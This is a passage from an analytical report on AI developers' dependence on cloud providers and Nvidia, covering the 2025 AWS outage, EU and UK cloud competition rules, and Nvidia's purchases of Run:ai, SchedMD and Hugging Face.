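AWS divides its cloud into regions, partly to keep a failure in one from spreading to others. In October 2025, a fault in Northern Virginia still affected customers elsewhere, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) explains how.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one copy of an AWS program was slowly applying an old list of DynamoDB's addresses. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a newer list and began deleting outdated lists. The first copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, and the second copy deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB's main regional name with no addresses. The program could not repair this, so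 engineers had to fix it themselves, and connections did not fully recover for nearly three hours.

The software that manages AWS's physical servers also depended on DynamoDB. Machines that were already running stayed up, but customers could not reliably start new ones until the following afternoon, 14 hours after the fault began. Some customers received an "insufficient capacity" error even though AWS had the servers, because the management software could not assign a server until it had regained control of it. A training job would probably have survived if its machines kept running, but would have stalled if it needed replacements.

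For about an hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to the AWS management console in regions outside Virginia. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world with AWS's standard user credentials, because Redshift looked up each user's groups in a system in Virginia. Redshift customers with accounts local to their clusters were unaffected. A company in Frankfurt could therefore have been locked out because a permission check failed in Virginia, even though its machines in Germany were working and its data was intact.

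heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) adds that the fault crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, along with Amazon's own video and music streaming. The outage is evidence of dependence, not of intent. Nobody at Amazon chose to lock these customers out, and Amazon's own business suffered with theirs.

A global failure of Microsoft 365 also cut members and staff of the British Parliament off from email and other services on 13 November 2026. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026), normal service returned by 18:00 and business in the Commons chamber went ahead. In UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, complained that the government could not tell her committee how much it was spending on computing or with whom. A government can't plan to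 replace its suppliers if it doesn't know which ones it depends on.

### What outsiders can detect

A customer always notices when its service stops completely and usually has a reason to complain in public, but outsiders may still not learn who stopped it. Reuters published its account of the Kherson shutdown almost three years after it happened, and people still argue about who disconnected Khan.

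Slowing a customer down is harder to detect than cutting it off. During the October outage, AWS limited how many requests customers could make to start machines and delayed some background work so that urgent requests went first. The public knows about these measures because AWS disclosed them. AWS commits to publishing a report when a problem has broad and significant customer impact, such as when a significant percentage of control-plane requests fail. A slowdown that affected one AI developer would not meet that standard, and the developer might attribute the lower speeds to ordinary congestion.

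Quietly ranking a customer lower in the queue leaves almost no public trace. Suppose a developer's jobs wait an hour on average, with a typical spread of an hour either way, and the operator adds a few minutes to each. To be reasonably sure that waits have become longer, the developer needs enough jobs from before and after the change for the extra delay to be twice the usual chance error:

```
jobs needed in each period ≈ 2 × (2 × spread ÷ added delay)²

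30 minutes added:  2 × (2 × 60 ÷ 30)² =  32 jobs
 6 minutes added:  2 × (2 × 60 ÷ 6)²  = 800 jobs
```

A developer that starts ten large jobs a month would need more than six years of records on each side to detect the six-minute delay. Even then, it would know only that its waits had grown, which would also happen if the pool were busier. To prove that the operator had favoured someone else, it would need the scheduler's settings or other customers' records. A lack of public cases of quiet ranking is therefore very weak evidence of how often operators do it.

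### What contracts can protect

| Customer | Warning | Time without service | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | About a day's formal notice | More than 10 days without full service | Refused to order restoration |
| Karim Khan | Talks between Microsoft and the ICC from February 2025 | Unclear; he moved to another email provider | No case reported |
| Nayara Energy | Little or none, by its own account | 12 days at most | Service returned before a ruling |
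| Israeli military unit | Public review, several weeks | Probably little effect on stored data | No case reported |
| Ukrainian forces near Beryslav | None reported | Length of outage unclear | No case reported |

No judge ordered a provider to restore service in any of these cases. Microsoft may have restored Nayara's service sooner because of Nayara's lawsuit, its own talks with the EU, or both.

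A notice period is only useful if it has few exceptions and is long enough to find a replacement. The exceptions in Parler's contract made its notice period useless. Length is the harder problem for a large AI developer, which may also have to move data and rewrite software before it can use another cloud. In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer lost 300,000 accelerators and needed nine months to replace them, so it lost 2.7 million accelerator-months. A month's notice would have reduced that loss to 2.4 million. If the developer could have replaced the machines in a month, the same notice would have prevented the loss.

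European governments worry more that Washington will order a provider to cut them off than that they will be cut off for breaching its terms. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end", and that its contracts commit it to support them. Microsoft has also set up a governance structure to give the EU more scrutiny of its operations in Europe, and he said Britain could join it.

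The promise to sue is useful because a government that expects a long court fight may hesitate to issue an order. But it does not commit Microsoft to keeping the service running. American sanctions normally bind a company while it challenges them, unless a judge suspends them, and Microsoft's staff could be prosecuted for ignoring them. Milward also argued that a company that "willingly" cut off its customers would soon have no business. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, was worried that a company could be forced to do so, because the US government had "a much bigger stick" than anyone else.

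Code escrow is meant for cases where the provider loses in court. A supplier leaves a copy of its software with a third party, who releases it if the supplier stops the service. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if that happened. The partners would still need engineers who understood the code and permission to use equipped data centres. Escrow might keep an existing European compute pool running under new management, but it would not help a European developer whose accelerators are in Virginia.

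Locally operated "sovereign" clouds go further by putting the machines, and sometimes the company that runs them, under local control. Milward offered Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run certain kinds of work for a limited time without a connection to Microsoft. In France, the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own Bleu, which was set up to offer Microsoft's cloud from French data centres.

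These arrangements deal with some risks better than others. If the operator is a subsidiary of an American company, the CLOUD Act of 2018 can require the parent to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Customers can encrypt stored files with keys that only they hold, which limits what the operator can read but does not stop it from closing the account. Local ownership and disconnected machines protect against a sudden closure, but American suppliers could still withhold software updates, spare parts and the next generation of chips, which could matter a lot to a compute pool whose chips age within a few years.

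Local ownership also doesn't protect a customer under sanctions. Aliyeva notes that companies outside the United States might avoid the ICC for fear of American penalties, so a European cloud with American customers could refuse to serve the court too. Nayara would have been no safer with a European cloud, because that provider would have had even less freedom than Microsoft to keep serving a company under EU sanctions.

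## EU and UK competition rules for cloud providers

A customer that fears losing its cloud account can protect itself by being ready to switch provider. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that less than 1% of customers switch in a year. Regulators in Britain and the EU have tried to make switching easier, mainly by cutting the cost of moving data. That helps a company with large files and ordinary servers much more than it helps an AI developer that needs thousands of linked accelerators.

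### Why customers stay

AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for rented raw computing across the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the CMA, and Google had 5–10%. AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated that prices 5% too high would cost UK customers about £500 million a year, though it did not estimate how much customers overpay.

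Egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, are the easiest barrier to measure. Customers' spending on egress doesn't show how large the barrier is, because low spending could mean that the fees are low or that they are high enough to stop customers from moving anything. The CMA's *Appendix M* therefore multiplied the amount of data each UK customer stored by the list price for sending that data from London over the internet.

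Spread over a three-year contract, the cost of moving everything once would be up to 5% of the average customer's annual cloud spending each year. If the customer had to pay it all in one year, it might be as much as 5–10%. The CMA publishes ranges because the exact figures are confidential. At least 90% of each provider's customers were in the lowest band, but a few would have paid more than 10% a year, and the smallest customers generally faced the highest fees relative to their spending.

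AWS and Microsoft objected that list prices ignore discounts. The CMA accepted that discounts would lower the figures for some customers, but said its method also understates the burden on data-heavy work, because it divides the fee by the customer's total spending. Even so, a cost of this size can't explain why so few customers leave. The CMA calls egress fees one barrier among several, and its *Appendix O* adds that some customers may not mention the fees because other obstacles seem larger.

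Those other obstacles are largely technical. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so a company that built its software around Amazon's database may have to rewrite it for Microsoft's. Its staff may know only one system and need retraining. A company that runs one application across two clouds also faces delays as data travels between them.

Many customers have also signed committed-spend agreements. Under the CMA's definition, quoted in Kaur's *CMA inquiry group publishes provisional findings of cloud services market investigation*, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a percentage discount. Ofcom, the communications regulator, worried in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* that these discounts push customers towards a single provider. The CMA decided that they do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals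 can profitably compete against them. This finding concerns the market as a whole, and a customer halfway through an agreement may still have a strong financial reason to stay.

Software licensing was a more serious problem. Microsoft charges AWS and Google more for some of its products than it charges some of its own cloud customers, which makes it more expensive for them to serve businesses that depend on Windows Server or SQL Server. In most cases, customers also can't use licences they already own on AWS or Google.

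The CMA paid much less attention to accelerators. It found that renting them out had little effect on competition in the rest of the cloud, because accelerators and ordinary servers are not substitutes and accelerators had few customers, mostly AI developers. Its evidence on switching therefore comes mainly from companies whose needs are quite different from those of a developer training a large model.

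### The gatekeeper cases against AWS and Azure

The European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act on 18 November 2025. Two examine whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, and the third examines whether the Act can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets*, 2025).

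Normally the Commission identifies gatekeepers by numbers. It presumes that a company is one if it meets all of these tests:

- The company has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
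- The service has reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the financial test, so AWS and Azure must fail the test on user numbers. Their direct customers are mostly organisations, and someone who watches a film on a streaming service hosted by AWS probably does not count as an AWS user.

The Commission can also designate a company as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act if it falls below the quantitative thresholds but has a significant impact on the EU market, offers an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position. It can consider lock-in, switching costs, scale and how many layers of the industry the company owns.

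On 25 June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure both qualify. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their large and entrenched customer bases, high switching costs, and capacity and investment that appear to have far outpaced competitors'. The Commission also says that AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure keep much of the resulting demand within their own ecosystems. The announcement gives no figures for lock-in or for how much AI influences purchasing, so outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

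Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. The two findings are compatible if the market changed quickly, and the CMA had expected AI to matter more over time. But the Commission will need to show that this change happened, since AI is a large part of its case.

Amazon replied that the Commission "fails to account for the range of cloud solutions available to European consumers" and could discourage investment, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*. Microsoft said the findings risked "tilting the market in an unhealthy direction". It complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini AI services, Maruccia reports in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*.

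Google's small share of the European cloud market weakens Microsoft's point for cloud services in general, but the point is much stronger for AI. Google owns more accelerators than anyone else, so a rule meant to govern access to them would have an obvious gap if it left Google out.

The June findings impose no duties, although headlines said that the EU had already named AWS and Azure gatekeepers. Under the Act, the Commission should aim to finish such investigations within 12 months, which in these cases means by 18 November 2026. There is no confirmed report of a final decision. If the Commission does designate the two services, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Maruccia notes that fines for breaking the rules can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

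### What designation would change

European lawmakers wrote most gatekeeper duties with app stores, search engines and online marketplaces in mind. The table shows how the most relevant duties would apply to a cloud provider.

| Duty under the Digital Markets Act | What it could mean for a cloud | Does it reach the allocation of accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Let users switch between services they reach through the platform | The provider could not block rivals' software on its cloud | No, only portability |
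| Give users free access to their data and the means to move it | A customer could export its data and perhaps detailed records of its own jobs | Not directly, though the records might reveal longer waits |
| Do not use business customers' private data to compete with them | The provider could not study a rival developer's usage to improve its own AI products | No, but it limits observation power |
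| Do not make one designated service a condition of using another | Microsoft could not require customers to take Windows in order to use Azure | No |
| Do not impose disproportionate conditions for ending a service | Customers could cancel more easily | No |
| Do not favour your own products in rankings | Little, because the duty concerns search results and listings | No |
| Offer business users fair and non-discriminatory access | Nothing at present, because the duty covers only app stores, search engines and social networks | No |

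The Act's ban on self-preferencing applies to ranking, which it defines as the prominence of goods and services on platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, or the relevance of search results. This definition doesn't include a queue of training jobs, so the ban doesn't cover a scheduler that puts the provider's own jobs first.

The fair-access duty is closer to the interconnection duties that regulators imposed on AT&T. The Act lets the Commission extend it from other platform services to the cloud after a market investigation, so the third investigation could matter more to AI developers than the two designation cases. An extended duty would still apply to a provider's general conditions of access. It might stop AWS from refusing all developers that compete with Amazon's models, but the Commission would have to go further to decide which of two customers gets the next 50,000 accelerators.

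### The Data Act's switching rules

The EU's Data Act applies to cloud providers whether or not they are gatekeepers. Since 11 January 2024, providers may charge customers no more than cost for switching, including egress fees, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*. After that date, providers may still charge egress fees at cost to customers who use two clouds side by side.

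Most of the Act's other switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. As adopted, they let a provider demand at most two months' notice, after which it must normally complete the switch within 30 days. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months. Providers of raw computing must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results at its new provider, while providers of more complex services must offer open interfaces. The Act does not ban early termination penalties, so a customer that switches may still owe money under a committed-spend agreement.

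Google, AWS and Microsoft each announced free switching worldwide in early 2024, but customers had 60 days to move. The credits from AWS and Google covered only one transfer of the stored data, and Microsoft excluded customers who wanted to move a single service. The CMA considered these terms inadequate because customers often run both clouds while they switch and may have to send some data more than once.

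### What Britain has done since 2025

The group that ran the CMA's investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. Like gatekeeper status, this would bring binding rules, but the CMA could tailor them to each company.

The CMA's board decided on 25 March 2026 not to open cloud investigations for the time being. It relied instead on changes that AWS and Microsoft had offered, which *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) lists. UK customers would have 180 days to switch without egress fees, even if they left only one service, and their contracts would include these rights. They would pay no more than cost to move data between clouds they use side by side. The two companies also agreed to link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

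The CMA's decision to shelve its cloud investigations surprised lawyers at Macfarlanes, whose *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* suggests that people will now ask whether the regulator is making too little use of its new powers. The CMA defends the decision on grounds of speed, and the companies did move quickly on fees. But the CMA found no material progress on software licensing, the barrier that benefits Microsoft most, and opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software in May.

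On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by February 2027. It also reported that AWS and Microsoft had removed transfer fees for customers who switch and had begun connecting their data centres to those of rivals, starting with Google. Next it wants the companies to make it easier for customers to manage logins and permissions across several clouds and to move systems they have designed to be portable.

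*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft welcomed a CMA finding that its cloud position did not justify designation. The CMA's announcement contains no such finding. In it, the regulator says it may still open a full cloud investigation and will publish another update in spring 2027.

Better tools for managing permissions would help customers that want to use several clouds, because each provider's control plane currently has its own permissions system. But none of the steps AWS and Microsoft have agreed to concerns who gets accelerators, at what price or in what order.

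Hogg and Bulla (2026) doubt that ending egress fees will do much even for ordinary cloud customers. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, they call it "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address the way large providers bundle their products. The CMA's measurements give their view some support, since the fees were a small share of most customers' spending.

### Moving a dataset and a training job

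A hypothetical developer in London stores 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of training data with AWS and rents 1,000 accelerators there at $3 an hour each. It wants to move everything to another cloud. AWS's long-standing list prices for sending data over the internet fall as the volume rises:

```
first     10,000 GB × $0.09   =      $900
next      40,000 GB × $0.085  =    $3,400
next     100,000 GB × $0.07   =    $7,000
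last   1,850,000 GB × $0.05   =   $92,500
total                             $103,800
```

The accelerators cost $72,000 a day, so the transfer costs less than a day and a half of computing, or about 0.4% of the developer's annual bill of $26 million. The developer might also pay for both sets of accelerators for two weeks while it tests the new set, need six engineers for two months at $20,000 a month each, and still owe $1.5 million under a committed-spend agreement.

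| Cost of moving | Amount | Do the rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring the data | $103,800 | Yes, by contract in the UK now and by law in the EU from 12 January 2027 |
| Paying for two pools for two weeks | $1,008,000 | No |
| Adapting and testing software | $240,000 | Partly, if open interfaces reduce the work |
| Unspent commitment | $1,500,000 | No |
| Total | $2,851,800 | |

Ending egress fees saves this developer less than 4% of the cost of moving. A film archive with the same amount of data and a cloud bill of only $600,000 a year would save about 17% of that bill, which could easily determine whether it moves.

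Direct links between data centres could help the developer more than the fee waiver does. Transferring 2 petabytes takes about 18 days at 10 gigabits a second, but less than two days at 100 gigabits a second. The training job's saved state is far smaller. If it fills 10 terabytes, transferring it takes a little over two hours at the slower speed.

The job could then resume the same day, provided the new cloud has 1,000 linked accelerators available. If none are available for three months and AWS has already closed the account, the developer loses 3,000 accelerator-months of work. Neither the Data Act nor AWS's promises to the CMA would give the developer a place in the new provider's queue.

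## Nvidia's purchases of scheduling software and Hugging Face

The British and European cloud rules apply to companies that rent out computing. Nvidia mostly sells chips to those companies, but since 2020 it has also bought makers of the network equipment and software that turn chips into a usable pool. It could make this software work better with its own chips than with anyone else's, which would make it harder for pool owners to buy from a rival. Nvidia does not run most of the pools that use the software, so it cannot close their customers' accounts or move a job down the queue.

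### From networking to models

| Company | Deal announced | What it provides | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | 2019 | Network equipment for clusters | About $7 billion | Completed in 2020 |
| Bright Computing | 2022 | Software that installs and monitors clusters | Not disclosed | Completed in 2022 |
| Run:ai | April 2024 | Software that divides accelerators among teams and jobs | $700 million | Completed in December 2024 |
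| SchedMD | December 2025 | The Slurm scheduler | Not disclosed | Completed |
| Hugging Face | September 2026 | A website where developers share AI models | $12.93 billion | Nvidia expects to close in the first half of 2027 |

Mellanox's InfiniBand links accelerators closely enough to share a training job, so buying the company let Nvidia sell whole clusters. Run:ai's scheduling software works on top of Kubernetes. Bjorlin argued in *NVIDIA to Acquire GPU Orchestration Software Provider Run:ai* that customers needed more sophisticated scheduling because their AI work was spread across clouds and their own data centres. Nvidia also planned to use Run:ai in DGX Cloud, its computing service, according to CRN's *Nvidia’s Run:ai Acquisition Gets Approved By EU Regulator*.

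Developers use Hugging Face to find models and often to learn how to run them, but it doesn't schedule training jobs. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, and they have shared at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's owner could see early which models are becoming popular and could present one brand of chip as the default for running them.

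Nvidia has also tried to place itself between developers and clouds. DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace it announced in May 2025, lets developers rent Nvidia chips from several smaller clouds through one service. If successful, such a marketplace could influence which clouds get customers, much as a router influences which models get used. But press reports in late 2025 described Nvidia retreating from the cloud business and using DGX Cloud mainly for its own engineers. Lepton's current size is unclear, and there is no good evidence that it directs much of the world's AI work.

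Nvidia gives much of its orchestration software away. In October 2026 it released the whole Run:ai platform as open source, and Nvidia (2026) lists eight companies, including the cloud companies Crusoe and Nebius, that are building it into their products. A month later, Nvidia (2026) announced two open-source projects that help clouds run Kubernetes on its chips. Nvidia can afford to do this because software that keeps accelerators busy makes them worth more to buyers.

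Open-source code can still favour one company's chips. A component of Run:ai that splits an accelerator among several jobs relies on CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's hardware. Anyone may read and change the code, but it is of little use to someone whose cluster uses AMD chips.

### How much runs on Slurm

Slurm has attracted more concern than Nvidia's other scheduling software because so many large machines depend on it. When Nvidia bought SchedMD, it reported that more than half of both the top 10 and the top 100 systems on the TOP500 list used Slurm. TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard mathematical test, but owners choose whether to submit results, and many companies leave their AI clusters off the list.

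SchedMD itself says that about 60% of supercomputers worldwide use Slurm, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Buy of Main Supercomputer Software Raises AI Chip Neutrality Concerns* (2026), which does not explain how SchedMD counted them. Neither figure measures Slurm's share of AI training. Reuters reports that Meta, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of training, while OpenAI uses a different method based on Google technology. Governments use Slurm on machines that forecast the weather and help develop nuclear weapons.

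Each site runs its own copy of Slurm, so employing Slurm's developers does not by itself let Nvidia see a laboratory's queue.

### Late support for rivals' chips

Five people told Reuters that some engineers and executives fear Nvidia will quietly favour itself, for instance by writing updates for its own chips before those for AMD's. Three of the five work in AI, two know how supercomputers operate, and all have used or developed systems with other companies' hardware. Several other specialists were not immediately worried but were watching closely. Some users hoped that Nvidia's money would speed up improvements they had wanted for years.

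Slurm detects accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon through add-ons that use the chip makers' own software. The add-ons can also identify which processor cores are nearest to each accelerator, which helps Slurm place jobs well. If a new chip has no add-on, an administrator can usually list the chips by hand, but that takes work and may leave some features unavailable, so late support could hurt a rival chip maker.

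The cost of a delay depends on whether it stops customers from using the chip or only slows them down. Suppose support for a rival's chip arrives six months late. The rival would have to cut its price by the share of the chip's useful life that the buyer loses:

```
chip unusable for 6 months, 36-month life:         6 ÷ 36    ≈ 17%
chip unusable for 6 months, 18-month life:         6 ÷ 18    ≈ 33%
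chip 10% slower for 6 months, 36-month life:     0.6 ÷ 36    ≈ 1.7%
```

The smallest of these figures is probably the most realistic for Slurm, because administrators can list chips by hand. A rival could cope with a disadvantage of that size, though it would add to the much larger disadvantage of competing with Nvidia's CUDA.

Those who fear favouritism point to Nvidia's 2022 purchase of Bright Computing. AI industry sources told Reuters that Bright's software still works with other hardware, but that Nvidia has optimised it for its own chips, so users of other chips get worse performance unless they do extra work. Nvidia dismissed this and said the software supports "nearly any CPU or GPU-accelerated cluster". Both accounts could be correct, since software can support a chip without running well on it. The Bright case gives some reason for suspicion but is far from proof, because the sources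 were anonymous and Reuters reported no measurements.

Nobody appears to have published measurements showing that Slurm has favoured Nvidia's chips since December 2025. That is weak evidence that Nvidia has been neutral, because less than a year has passed and few new chips have appeared. Nvidia's *Integrating QPUs into Supercomputing Centers Using Slurm HRES Plugins* (2026) describes add-ons that connect supercomputers to quantum processors, which Nvidia doesn't sell, so at least some of its work on Slurm supports hardware other than its own.

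Favouritism in Slurm should be easier to detect than in a cloud provider's queue, because Slurm's code and change history are public. An engineer told Reuters that an early test would be how quickly Nvidia adds Slurm support for AMD chips due in late 2026 compared with Nvidia's own products, such as InfiniBand. A fair test would measure the time from when each company submits working code, since AMD might submit its code later. Even then, Nvidia's products might get support sooner without any intention to harm AMD, because Nvidia promised to "accelerate SchedMD's access to new systems" and programmers can support a chip sooner if they get it early.

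### What it would take to fork Slurm

Nvidia's main reply is that Slurm is open source and that Nvidia will keep developing it as "vendor-neutral" software. Slurm's licence, the GNU General Public License, supports this reply because it lets anyone use, change and redistribute the program, even to compete with Nvidia. Anyone who distributes a changed version must provide the source code on the same terms. Nvidia cannot withdraw the versions already published. It would also struggle to release later versions under a closed licence, because other organisations hold the copyright in parts of the code, some of which dates from Slurm's origins at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

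If users lose confidence in Nvidia, they can therefore start a fork, an independent version of the program with its own developers. SchedMD had about 40 employees when Nvidia bought it. Suppose a fork needed as many people, at $300,000 each a year, and 51 large sites shared the bill:

```
40 × $300,000      = $12 million a year
$12 million ÷ 51   ≈ $235,000 per site
```

At $3 an hour each, that amount would rent about nine accelerators for a year. Large laboratories could easily afford it, and AMD, Intel or Google might gladly pay all of it.

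A fork of Slurm would be harder to staff than to fund, because many of the engineers who know Slurm best now work for Nvidia. The fork would also need chip makers to test their products with it, cloud providers to offer it, and administrators to trust it with machines worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It could copy Nvidia's improvements at first, but this would get harder as the two versions diverged.

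Users also need a reason to move at the same time. When the company behind the database Redis changed its licence in March 2024, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a fork called Valkey within about a week. If Nvidia gradually let support for rivals' chips decline, no single event would prompt users to move together. One laboratory might lose patience after a three-month delay, while another with only Nvidia chips would notice nothing.

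Control over Slurm's development therefore matters more than ownership of its code. Nvidia employs the people who decide which changes enter the official version, when new versions come out and whose problems get attention first. It also sells support to SchedMD's hundreds of customers. A rival can write an improvement to Slurm and share it with anyone, but must keep adapting it to each new release unless Nvidia accepts it into the official version.

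Some users have alternatives to Slurm. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore that has ranked first in the world, runs Flux, a scheduler the laboratory developed. OpenAI does not use Slurm either. But these organisations have unusually strong engineering teams, and a small university would find it much harder to replace a scheduler its researchers have used for years.

### Why the European Commission cleared Run:ai

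Run:ai had so little revenue that Nvidia's purchase fell well below the EU's thresholds for merger review. Italy's competition authority reviewed it under a "call-in" power, which lets a national authority examine a small deal that might harm competition. The Italian authority then asked the European Commission to take over. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that an earlier ruling by the EU's top court allows such a referral only if the national authority has jurisdiction over the deal.

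Because Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete with each other, the Commission examined whether Nvidia could make its accelerators work badly with other companies' scheduling software, or make Run:ai work badly with other companies' accelerators. In its announcement, reproduced in EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, the Commission accepted that Nvidia probably dominates the market for data-centre GPUs, its main type of accelerator. But it concluded that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to shut out rival schedulers, because widely used tools keep them compatible with Nvidia's chips. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this.

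The Commission was also not concerned that Run:ai's software might become worse for other chips, because Run:ai had no significant position in its market and customers could buy similar software elsewhere or write their own. The Commission approved the deal without conditions in December 2024.

Ten days earlier, nine civil-society organisations had asked for a full investigation. In their submission, ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), they warned that Nvidia could sell its chips, CUDA and Run:ai as a package that rivals could not match. They also doubted that an open-source promise would help, since a company can attach restrictions to open software or close access later. The Commission's announcement contains no finding about such packages. Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* describes the purchase as a way for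 Nvidia to reinforce its dominance.

The Commission's reasoning was convincing for Run:ai, a small start-up with plenty of competitors, and Nvidia's later release of the code weakens the critics' warning that the company would close access. But much of that reasoning would not apply to SchedMD, because its scheduler runs on more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers. That is a significant position, even if some users could replace the scheduler.

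A company of about 40 people would almost certainly fall below the EU's normal thresholds as well, so regulators would probably need call-in powers to review a purchase like SchedMD. Nvidia is trying to limit the use of those powers. Although the Commission had approved the Run:ai deal, Nvidia asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's acceptance of the Italian referral (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). At a hearing in March 2026, Nvidia's lawyers called the referral an "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers and said it affected all of the company's transactions (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026).

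The court had not ruled by June. Geoffrey Gray, an Irish competition official, said a win for Nvidia would leave several national authorities reviewing the same deal at different times (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Nine EU countries have call-in powers, and another 12 are due to get them.

### The Justice Department's questions

The US Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. On 28 October 2026, Reuters described the department's recent questions in a report that NDTV republished. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

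Officials have asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI through Hugging Face, and how it might use the site to harm rivals. They have also examined the purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai. Separately, they have asked whether Nvidia has pressured its customers and whether it unfairly offered more AI chips to those who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers in 2025.

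The questions about chip allocation matter most to anyone trying to build a compute pool now. Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 accelerators. Nvidia offers it 6,000, or all 10,000 if it also buys Nvidia network equipment that costs $20 million more than a competitor's. If the company can rent out accelerators for $3 an hour each, the additional 4,000 could bring in about $105 million a year. The company might well pay the extra $20 million even if it preferred the competitor's equipment. The competitor could not win the sale just by making a better switch, because it has no scarce accelerators to offer.

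No one has shown that Nvidia made offers like this. Reuters stresses in its report that government investigations are not evidence of wrongdoing, and this one may end without a lawsuit. Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters also says there is no indication that Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia stock, has been involved.

### Blocking, binding or handing over

The Justice Department could sue to block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which would be much simpler than forcing Nvidia to sell the company later. Nvidia's earlier attempt to buy the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after regulators objected. It is too late to block the purchase of SchedMD, and ordering Nvidia to sell that company might not undo the purchase if SchedMD's engineers preferred to stay at Nvidia.

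A September 2026 judgment by the EU's General Court makes it easier to argue for blocking a deal between companies that don't compete with each other. The court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, which dominates online hotel bookings in Europe, from buying the flight-booking company Etraveli. The deal might have raised Booking's share of hotel bookings by only a few tenths of a percentage point, according to Mondaq's *A Few Tenths Of A Per Cent Was Enough*, but the court accepted that a deal can do serious harm by making an already dominant position harder to challenge.

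A similar case against Nvidia would need evidence that Hugging Face affects which chips people buy. People who book a flight often need a hotel next, so the Commission could explain how Etraveli would bring Booking more customers. But someone who downloads a model may already have the machines to run it, or may rent whatever a cloud has available. The argument would be stronger if Hugging Face's default settings led many developers to choose Nvidia's chips.

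A regulator could instead allow the deal on binding neutrality terms. So far Nvidia has only made promises. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pledged that Hugging Face would stay open to all clouds and computing platforms and would not require Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Huang then resigned in November 2026, before the deal had closed. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to keep fighting for open-source AI regardless of who leads Nvidia.

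Binding terms would suit Slurm fairly well. A regulator could require Nvidia to review rivals' code within a fixed number of days and explain any rejections, and outsiders could check whether it met the deadlines. Terms for Hugging Face would be harder to enforce, because its owner could favour some models or chips through search results and recommendations. The Commission rejected Booking's offer to show customers rival hotels partly because the ranking algorithm would have been hard to monitor.

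China's competition regulator has already imposed binding conditions on one Nvidia purchase, that of Mellanox in 2020. The conditions included fair supply to Chinese customers and a ban on forcing them to buy chips and network equipment together. In September 2025 the regulator said that a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in breach of China's antimonopoly law. It gave few details and made the announcement during trade talks with the United States, so outsiders cannot tell how far it was acting on competition concerns and how far it was using its power over the deal as a bargaining tool.

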